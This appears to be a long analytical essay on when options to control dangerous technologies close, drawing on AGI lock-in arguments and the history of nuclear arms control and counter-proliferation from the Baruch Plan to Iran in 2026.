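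David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what controls it needs. By the time the effects are known, the economy depends on it and control has become slow and expensive. Similarly, in Gans's version of the example, a larger first step makes people more likely to notice the harm but leaves them with more that they cannot undo.

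Dependence on a technology can last for decades without being permanent. Drivers began using leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can easily correct if they turn out to be a mistake, which means giving something up to keep the ability to stop. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI. Governments that act too early may stifle innovation or fix bad rules in place, and those that act too late may have lost the chance to intervene. The paper recommends building the capacity to govern AI now and choosing the rules later.

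A much longer closure is the subject of Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that it would let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument has three steps:

- The institution stores its goals in digital minds. Error correction and copies in many places protect them from damage.
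- AI systems loyal to those goals replace the officials and soldiers on whom earlier regimes depended. If their goals seem to be drifting, the institution restarts an original copy and asks for its judgment.
- If the institution begins with overwhelming economic and military power, it can watch potential rivals and stop them from building anything that threatens it.

These steps would remove the usual reasons regimes end, such as invasion, rebellion and the death of leaders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the first and third steps solid. They are less sure of the second, because nobody yet knows how to give AI systems reliable goals or keep those goals stable for so long. They claim that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. Removing only one cause of change may achieve little. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which they mention, suggests that the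 average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

Holden Karnofsky relied on a similar idea in his writing about the importance of this century, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes) he called it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* goes into far more detail, but it is still an argument about technology that doesn't exist.

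Durations this long can overwhelm the rest of the calculation. If a harmful outcome has even a 1% chance of lasting a million years, its expected duration is at least 10,000 years, while the break-even point in the example is five years. By that reasoning, almost any restraint is justified, even restraint based on a deadline that was never real. But restraint might also lock something in, such as a government with permanent control over who may use AI, and the same calculation would then count against restraint. The result depends on which kind of lock-in is more plausible, and the size of the numbers doesn't help to decide that.

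In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a regime does not need the technology for permanent control at the start. A world government could secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the means of permanent control, and he thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity.

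How long such a regime lasts depends on its chance of failure in each round. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has a 53% chance of surviving six rounds (630 years) and a 12% chance of surviving twenty (more than ten million years). For permanent control to be likely, the risk of failure has to keep shrinking each round. MacAskill gives reasons to expect this from advanced AI, including better forecasting, fewer disruptive inventions and leaders who need not die. No past regime has had these advantages, so history offers little evidence about whether they would be enough.

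The same technology could also allow new kinds of agreement. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's systems and verify their goals. Nobody can do this now, so such a treaty is not yet an option.

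## The attempt to put atomic energy under international control, 1945–1955

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up, on conditions that the Soviet Union rejected. Inspectors could have counted the few bombs that existed in the 1940s, but the two governments could not agree on terms. Although their positions had moved somewhat closer by 1955, they had by then produced so much bomb material that nobody could check whether a country had given it all up. By 1959 they had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

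### The plans of 1946

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing it is the hardest part of building a bomb, so American plans for control focused on uranium mines and the plants that produced fissile material. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea of international control to 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks. Bohr thought he had made an impression, but the meeting mainly led Roosevelt to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

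In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority completed the most detailed American plan. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did not think inspections alone could work. They proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own all fissile material and run every mine and plant with military uses. Countries could operate power stations under licence, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no country would end up with all of them. The United States would hand over its bombs in the final stage.

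President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, and gave him the power to make policy. Baruch added swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to stop countries from using their Security Council veto to avoid punishment. He left mining and refining to private companies. His plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would reveal nothing comparable at that stage. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could collect the information and then abandon the process.

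Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed reversing its order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and punish violators under their own laws. They would consider measures to ensure compliance only after that, according to the US Department of Energy history *International Control*, from OSTI. Gromyko's proposal also kept the Security Council veto.

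Each government therefore wanted the other to take the first serious risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, thought the order of steps in the American plan was unreasonable. He argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. Wallace also thought the dispute about the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war.

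The commission approved Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Further talks also failed, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

### When Americans expected the Soviet bomb

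Many American officials saw little need to hurry, because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. One US war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, follows the official estimates from 1946 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

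| Date of US estimate | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | The same as in July 1948 |

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) put the "most probable" date of the first Soviet atomic bomb nearly four years too late. Even the earliest date it considered "remotely possible" was ten months too late. Over three years, the analysts had made their forecast more precise but less accurate.

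CIA analysts also failed to notice that the date had passed. On 3 September, an American weather plane between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust from the test. Yet the analysts still gave mid-1953 in a paper of 20 September, three days before Truman announced the explosion (Burr 2009). The CIA's director later told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date the analysts had given, but the committee's chairman read out the estimate of mid-1953, and one senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

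The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the country had little good ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up foreign supplies. But the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals. Evidence of this came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, where an informant reported shipments of 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for such pure calcium on that scale was to extract uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts saw that this pointed to a large programme, but concluded that it could not be going well because they thought the country lacked the uranium.

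Analysts also based their timetable on the American project, although Soviet scientists knew from the start that a bomb would work and had information from spies. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, their first test might have come in 1950 or 1951, close to the British estimate of January 1951. The CIA's most probable date would still have been about two to three years late.

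These errors would have badly misled anyone calculating the latest start for an agreement. Suppose a control agency had to be working before the first Soviet bomb and needed two years to set up. A government that expected the bomb in mid-1953 would have thought it could start as late as mid-1951. A very cautious government that planned for the earliest date the CIA considered possible would have started by mid-1948. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, so the actual deadline was August 1947. Planning for the earliest date in a forecast protects against uncertainty that the forecasters know about, but here they had ruled out a bomb as early as 1949.

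Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two science administrators, had made a better estimate with much less information. In September 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, they advised the US government that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five years after their memorandum and four years after the first American test.

### Was an agreement ever possible?

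The chance of international control may have closed well before the Soviet atomic test. Zaidi and Dafoe think the attempt had so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. By their account, the Truman administration had lost any hope of agreement by the middle of 1946, three years before the test, and continued the talks for propaganda. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay about the Baruch Plan and superintelligent AI, puts the closing date later, with the test effectively ending the chance of a central atomic authority.

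Soviet records point to an even earlier date. Stalin started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Cables from his archive show that he followed the negotiations closely, and in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Holloway does not think this means that Stalin wanted an agreement or believed in one. Approving the proposal also made sense as a way to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons."

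Inspection posed a further problem, even if the leaders were sincere. To rule out a secret Soviet programme, inspectors would have needed access to much of the country. Their findings would have revealed targets for American bombers when the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to retaliate with.

Historians disagree about several parts of this history. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Katherine Sibley for the view that the discovery of Soviet spying damaged American trust, and Gregg Herken for the opposite view. Espionage probably also made the American offer less attractive to Stalin, who already had some of the secrets the United States was proposing to share. Some historians think Baruch designed his plan as propaganda, while others think he wanted a deal, but only one that required no substantial American concessions. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his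 successors might have been more accommodating.

The evidence favours the view that no terms would have been acceptable to both leaders, but there is much less evidence on the Soviet side, and Gromyko's remark is a recollection from decades later. If that view is right, the Soviet test in August 1949 did not close the option of an agreement, because that option did not exist. The test did mean that an agreement would have to disarm two countries instead of one. But it also reduced the inequality between them, and Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military power among the conditions that might have made a bargain easier.

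The supposed deadline led some people to call for war. In 1947, the US defence secretary James Forrestal described the time before any rival could attack with weapons of mass destruction as "our years of opportunity". The military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to threaten atomic attacks on Soviet nuclear plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. According to someone who heard him speak, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that America should strike before the Soviet Union had the bomb, because afterwards it would be too late. Yet the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where to aim them. American planners expected a general war to kill millions of people. The monopoly ended without such a war, and the Soviet Union never attacked the United States with atomic bombs.

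### Why nobody could account for the bombs

Meanwhile, both countries kept producing fissile material. To check that a country has given up all its bombs, inspectors have to work out how much material it has ever made. They estimate this from the operating records of its reactors and enrichment plants, subtract what it used in tests or lost as waste, and compare the remainder with what it hands over. Poor measurements, missing records and residue in pipes all make the estimate uncertain. If some material seems to be missing, inspectors may be unable to tell whether it went into waste or hidden bombs.

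The same percentage error matters much more when the stock is large. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, defines a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium as 25 kg, measured by its content of uranium-235. This is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. Suppose inspectors can determine past production to within 2%:

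| Total past production | Uncertainty of 2% | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 2 kg | 0.08 |
| 1.25 tonnes | 25 kg | 1 |
| 10 tonnes | 200 kg | 8 |
| 100 tonnes | 2 tonnes | 80 |

If past production is S and the relative error is u, the number of significant quantities that could be missing is uS / 25 kg. Inspectors can rule out a single hidden bomb only while this number is below one. With a 2% error, the stock must be below 1.25 tonnes. For a stock of 100 tonnes, they would have to cut the error eightyfold, to 0.025%.

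At the UN disarmament talks in March 1955, American diplomats said they doubted that any foreseeable plan could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons, because of the difficulty of "accounting fully for all past production". This account comes from a US government chronology in the Eisenhower Library, which the human-rights organisation ICAAD has put online.

On 10 May, the Soviet Union made a similar admission in a new disarmament proposal. The chronology on ICAAD's site quotes the Soviet statement that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for evading inspections and secretly making atomic and hydrogen bombs. The Soviet Union still proposed to ban nuclear weapons, with a halt to tests as one of the first steps. It also suggested control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to guard against surprise attack. An August 1955 press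 report on Papers Past, *The West And Soviet To Take New Look At Arms Control*, said the proposals went some way towards a British and French plan for disarmament in stages.

Stalin died in 1953, and his successors were more willing to discuss terms, though it is uncertain how far they would have gone. By then, neither side could have proved to the other that it had handed over every bomb. This fits the pattern in which political will returns after a physical change has made the original intervention ineffective.

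The United States responded by no longer pursuing elimination. On 26 May, Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, recommended this change to the National Security Council. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that Eisenhower substantially agreed that there was little chance of removing the danger through a ban. Stassen wanted to concentrate on bombers and other means of delivery, and on warning of surprise attack. In July, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and inspect each other from the air. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, known as Open Skies.

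How much a few hidden bombs matter depends on whether the goal is to limit arsenals or eliminate them. Stassen was not particularly worried that the Soviet Union might smuggle a few bombs to China during the first phase of his plan, because the United States would still have its large nuclear arsenal. If every country had disarmed, a few hidden bombs could have been decisive. An accounting error of 80 bombs therefore rules out verified elimination but may be tolerable under a limit that leaves each side with thousands.

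The accounting problem was real, but it also suited a government that wanted to keep its weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955) records Stassen telling a Soviet diplomat in August that earlier American positions were now "reserved and inactive", meaning that the United States would neither withdraw nor reaffirm them. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the UN, disliked this and asked in his *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)* for permission to lift the reservation, including on the prohibition of nuclear weapons. In public, however, he defended the American position, calling it "a matter of technical fact, which only new technical developments could alter", according to the United Nations record of the debate. By his argument, verified elimination was in hard closure with the methods of 1955, though better methods might one day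 reopen it.

### What was still possible

The United States later proposed that countries put all their future fissile material to peaceful uses under international supervision, because inspectors can measure new production as it happens. An American delegate told the United Nations that no scientific method could find all the material already produced. The proposal would have capped military stocks without requiring anyone to account for them, but it failed in the 1960s for political reasons. According to the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are*, leaders on both sides used such proposals to calm public fears and never let diplomacy override their military plans.

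Governments had more success keeping the bomb from additional countries. In July 1955, about ten weeks after its disarmament proposal, the Soviet Union said it was ready to negotiate on an international atomic energy agency. The IAEA began work in 1957, with much less power than Acheson and Lilienthal's committee had wanted for its Authority. It would help countries use nuclear energy and check that they weren't diverting material to weapons, but it would not own the world's mines and plants. At first the Soviet Union supported India and other developing countries in opposing strict checks.

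The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by then, and the treaty let them keep their arsenals but committed them to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material. The growth of the American and Soviet stocks had made it impossible to verify disarmament in those two countries, but most of the other members had little or no fissile material, so inspectors could start counting from near zero.

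The NPT did not achieve what the planners of 1946 wanted, because five countries kept their bombs and the Soviet arsenal continued to grow until the mid-1980s. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that IAEA inspections apply mostly to regional powers and great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive. They find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

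### Lessons that writers on AI draw

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology with a strong precedent, but think it may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. They therefore want governments to reconsider an international monopoly like the one proposed in the 1946 Baruch Plan. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than limits on every country's AI development, but countries might have to give up some sovereignty. They say it is too soon to know which approach is most feasible. Signore Galilei draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Baruch Plan and argues that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and calls for agreements on AI that make doing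 so politically easier.

Zaidi and Dafoe find it encouraging that a proposal as radical as international ownership of atomic plants became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. But they warn that several conditions were more favourable then than they are for AI now. Governments controlled nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI. Everyone had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test and control the supply of nuclear material with fairly little disruption to industry, whereas an agreement on AI would have to cover untracked chips in a much larger commercial market. Once a country can reliably retaliate, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing an advantage. They also caution that the 1940s are a single case, which one large shock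 might have changed, so they put more weight on how officials made decisions than on the attempt's failure.

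## Stopping national nuclear weapons programmes

When a country is trying to build its first bomb, other governments can attack its plants, withhold aid, offer rewards for stopping or negotiate limits. These options close at different times. The programmes of China, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran show which options other governments lost, when, and whether anyone knew at the time.

### China, 1963–1964

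*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) gives the most detailed account of the American debate about China's nuclear programme. According to a summary by the National Security Archive (2001), President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear facilities or sending in covert paramilitary teams, and American officials discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials.

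In July 1963, Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Burr and Richelson think such action could have included a military strike, while the historian Lawrence Freedman thinks Kennedy had nothing specific in mind. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested.

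Meanwhile, the State Department was studying how much a Chinese bomb would matter. In October 1963 it concluded that the bomb would help China deter attacks on its own territory, as Burr notes, but that the United States would remain far stronger. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the study's finding that "present policies require no change". In April 1964, another State Department paper estimated that a strike would disable China's nuclear facilities for perhaps four or five years at best.

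In late August 1964, American analysts noticed that China's nuclear test site was nearly ready, but they expected no test before the end of the year because they thought China lacked the fissile material. On 15 September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one on 16 October. American analysts had made a similar mistake about Soviet uranium in the 1940s. The mistake about China probably made little difference, because the government did not want to strike anyway.

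China's first nuclear test, in 1964, ended any chance of keeping it from getting the bomb, but bombing its nuclear facilities was still physically possible. In 1969, during border fighting with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. But by then an attacker had to fear nuclear retaliation.

The Diplomat's title overstates the role of the State Department study, since the lack of Soviet support and the short delay a strike would achieve also counted against attacking. But the study did address how bad it would be to miss the deadline, which people often neglect when they argue about deadlines. Johnson's advisers knowingly let the option lapse. If they had treated the first test as a deadline they had to meet whatever the consequences, they might have started a war to gain a few years.

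### Pakistan, 1979–1990

The United States pressured Pakistan mainly through aid. The 1976 Symington amendment prohibited aid to countries outside the NPT that began enriching uranium for weapons. President Carter suspended aid under this law in 1979, after the United States discovered an enrichment plant at Kahuta. Burr describes how the Reagan administration then worked with Congress to exempt Pakistan for five years, because Pakistan was passing American aid to the guerrillas fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan. Congress added conditions, including that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a bomb.

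The exemption moved the legal limit from starting to enrich uranium, an early step, to testing a bomb, which is the last. American officials tried to set limits in between:

- In July 1982, Reagan sent General Vernon Walters to confront Pakistan's ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, with "incontrovertible intelligence" about secret purchases of nuclear technology, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.
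- In December 1982, Reagan told Zia in person not to assemble or test a bomb, pass on the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or extract plutonium without inspections. The National Security Archive reports that American officials found Zia had lied about Pakistan's nuclear activities, but that this finding conflicted with the priority they gave to Afghanistan.
- In 1985, Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device.

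The documents in Burr (2015), *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, show that US officials argued over whether to enforce the limits at all. One arms control official suspected that the State Department had influenced the trial of a Pakistani nuclear smuggler to avoid upsetting relations with Pakistan. In June 1986, the head of the US arms control agency was still sending the White House possible responses, in a letter titled *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Programs and US Security Assistance*. Pakistan received about $600 million a year in American aid during the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service.

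Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. Later that year, President George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan once more, although officials knew that it had probably crossed some of the earlier limits. In October 1990 he could no longer do so, and most aid stopped. By then it was too late to prevent Pakistan from getting a bomb, and the United States could only use the law to punish it for having one.

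Scholars disagree about when it became impossible to prevent a Pakistani bomb. Most date Pakistan's status as a covert nuclear power to 1990, but *Pakistan's Nuclear Program* argues that it began much earlier, perhaps in 1979. If 1979 is right, the limits of the 1980s all came too late to stop Pakistan from becoming able to build a bomb, though they might still have restricted what it built.

It is also uncertain whether the threat of losing aid would ever have worked. In 1971 Pakistan had lost a war to India and, when Bangladesh seceded, more than half its population. India had then tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan's programme continued after Carter suspended aid. But the United States had good intelligence and considerable leverage, and for most of the decade it chose not to use that leverage.

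### North Korea, 1994–2006

In 1992, inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. In the spring of 1994, the country removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of past production. American intelligence analysts thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, so it may have been too late to keep the country from getting any bomb, but it was not too late to prevent a larger arsenal.

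The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon. The Pentagon expected to be able to destroy it, but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would fire on Seoul. This danger existed before North Korea had a usable nuclear weapon, and it has discouraged attacks ever since.

The two governments instead signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant and let inspectors monitor the fuel rods. In return, the United States promised annual shipments of fuel oil, and an international consortium would build two reactors less suited to making bombs.

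The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002, American diplomats accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and soon began extracting plutonium from the stored rods, which held enough for about half a dozen bombs. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006 and now has dozens of warheads.

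The option of keeping this North Korean plutonium in a known place under observation closed in 2003, because once the plutonium had left the storage pond, no outsider could be sure where it was. Everyone could see the option closing, since North Korea expelled the inspectors openly. But the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and the Bush administration was divided over whether to negotiate with North Korea at all.

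Critics of the Agreed Framework rightly point out that North Korea cheated on it by pursuing uranium enrichment. But its defenders have the better argument about timing, because the enrichment effort was still far from producing a bomb, whereas the end of the freeze made plutonium available within months. The freeze also had a lasting effect on two larger reactors that North Korea had been building, which could have produced plutonium for many more bombs each year. They deteriorated during the freeze, and North Korea never finished them.

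### Iran and the "zone of immunity"

In November 2011, Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran's nuclear programme would soon enter a "zone of immunity". Iran was spreading its work over more sites and protecting them better, including at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. Barak, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, defined the zone as the point beyond which Israel might be technically unable to carry out a "surgical operation". He was describing a point of no return for one intervention, an Israeli air strike, an option that would close as Iran's facilities became better protected.

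The United States had more time because it had heavier bombs that could reach deep underground, and aircraft large enough to carry them. According to *Restraining an Ally* (2018), US defence secretary Leon Panetta told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", whereas the United States could "deliver the knockout punch". The two governments also disagreed about what to prevent. Israel wanted to stop Iran from becoming able to build a bomb quickly whenever it chose, while President Obama wanted to stop Iran from building one, which would happen later, if at all.

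These differences help explain why Israel was in a hurry. If it waited until only the United States could destroy the plants, it would have to trust an ally to act. But the United States was still fighting in Afghanistan and recovering from the financial crisis, and Obama faced an election in November 2012.

Barak's estimates were much less definite than his warnings. In the November 2011 interview, he first said that in "probably three quarters" of a year nobody would be able to do anything practical about the programme. When pressed, he said he couldn't be sure whether it was two quarters or three, according to the Washington Institute. In February 2012 he told a conference that "later is too late", according to the Jewish Journal. His first estimate had pointed to about August 2012, but The Jewish Press (2012) reported that by November of that year he had moved the critical point to spring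 or early summer 2013.

Israel also had reasons to make the deadline sound close. *Restraining an Ally* argues that Israeli leaders created a war scare to get tougher sanctions and a firmer American commitment. Barak later wrote in Tablet that one of Israel's conditions for a strike was being able to show compelling urgency, with the zone of immunity approaching. This doesn't mean he invented the danger, but outsiders had to rely on the estimate of a government that benefited from an early date. Because no strike took place, nobody could check whether one would have worked.

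### Breakout time and the 2015 agreement

Analysts usually measure how close Iran was to a bomb by breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb with the material and equipment it already has. It does not include turning the uranium into a working weapon, which could take months or longer. Analysts focus on uranium because inspectors can monitor the plants that make it, while a government can do the remaining work in small workshops that are hard to find.

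Breakout time determines how much warning other governments have. If inspectors need time D to notice a dash for a bomb, governments need time R to decide on a response, and the response takes time A to work, they can stop the dash at the uranium stage only if

D + R + A < breakout time

Suppose these take one month, four months and one month. If the breakout time is a year, that leaves six months to spare, but if it is two weeks, the response comes about five and a half months too late. Suppose also that inspectors visit once every 30 days. A two-week breakout that begins at a random moment has a 47% chance of overlapping with a visit, and one that begins just after a visit could finish before the next.

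In the 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits that lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. It shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, put most of its centrifuges into monitored storage, and stopped enriching uranium at Fordow. Inspectors gained more access, and other countries lifted sanctions. Some of the main limits were due to expire after ten to fifteen years.

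The agreement did not destroy Iran's protected sites, so it did little to change what an Israeli strike could achieve. Its main benefit was a longer warning. Negotiations lasted more than two years, from a direct secret channel between the United States and Iran in March 2013 to the final text in July 2015. An interim deal in November 2013 limited Iran's programme. Without it, Iran could have shortened its breakout time during the talks.

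President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. By October 2023, Iran could have produced enough material for its first bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026). It then stayed close to this point for more than a year and a half without building a bomb. Breakout time measures how quickly a government could produce enough material for a bomb if it decided to, so a short breakout time doesn't mean that a bomb is imminent.

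### What the strikes closed and what they left open

In October 2024, Barak told the Guardian that it was too late for a strike to set Iran's programme back significantly (Borger, 2024, *Israel may launch 'symbolic' attack on Iran nuclear facilities, says Ehud Barak*). He had already argued, as The Jerusalem Post reported, that attacking a country so close to a bomb might even make it hurry to build one.

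That same month, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iran's best air defence systems. Israel had also badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group whose rockets Iran had relied on to deter an attack. Underground protection had made an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear sites harder over the years, but Brewer explains that these losses left the sites more exposed. At the end of 2024, the main obstacle was American opposition, which Brewer thinks had kept Israel from attacking the sites that year.

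Israel attacked in June 2025, this time without that opposition. A few days later, much of the enrichment work at Fordow was reportedly still intact, and Brookings' *Israel strikes Iran. What happens next?* concluded that Israel needed advanced American weapons to damage the plant seriously. Barak said only a new agreement or a full-scale war to topple the regime could stop Iran, and that he did not believe any American president would choose such a war (Arab News' *Former Israeli PM Ehud Barak*). About a week later, American bombers struck Fordow and two other sites. In February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war, which Brewer describes as aimed at toppling the government.

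The June 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one that inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Barak was therefore right that Israel could not do the job alone. But he also said in 2011 that soon nobody would be able to do anything practical, and American bombs were still effective more than thirteen years later.

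The bombs did not eliminate Iran's stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium, which Brewer reports was in tunnels too deep for American weapons to reach. The option of bombing the uranium was therefore already in hard closure for the United States as well, at least with the weapons it had. A claim that "the window has closed" on bombing Iran could be true or false depending on whether the target is the plants or the uranium.

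The strikes also ended international monitoring of that uranium. The IAEA's last estimate was 440.9 kg, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that this figure dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and that the agency cannot establish how much uranium there is now or where it is. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik in July 2026 that he believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear sites.

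On 12 June 2025, Iran told the UN nuclear agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the strikes prevented the visit, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. As of November 2026, the only facility it had inspected in Iran since the strikes was the Bushehr power station. Iran refuses to discuss wider inspections while it is under threat of attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

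Diplomacy has not yet settled what will happen to Iran's enriched uranium. US officials said a June 2026 memorandum required Iran to at least dilute it (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). The ceasefire collapsed in July, and by late November talks had stalled over the stockpile (Webindia123). Iran's security chief insists the uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL).

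The military campaign thus set the programme back by damaging the plants, but made it harder to know by how long. When the plants were working and regularly inspected, analysts could calculate a breakout time. Now they have to guess whether Iran can reach its enriched uranium and whether it has a secret plant to enrich it further. Iran may be further from a bomb than it was in early June 2025, but other countries could have less warning of one.

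### Countries that gave up nuclear weapons

A country can give up nuclear weapons after building them. South Africa built six in the 1970s and 1980s and dismantled them around 1990. It joined the NPT in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed the former programme in 1993. The war in neighbouring Angola was winding down, the Soviet threat had faded, and the government wanted to end its international isolation. Some historians think it also did not want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress.

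Inspectors could check South Africa's account because its programme was small and its officials cooperated. The officials opened their sites and handed over years of operating records. South Africa had made only several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a 2% error in a total of 500 kg is 10 kg, less than half of the IAEA's significant quantity.

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. By the end of 1996 they had sent all of them to Russia. Moscow had kept the codes for launching the long-range missiles, so the three countries could not use the weapons freely. Ukraine could probably have gained control of some, but it would have faced enormous expense and the hostility of both Russia and the United States. In return for giving them up, it received money, reactor fuel and assurances that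 other countries would respect its borders. Russia broke those assurances by invading in 2014, and again on a much larger scale in 2022.

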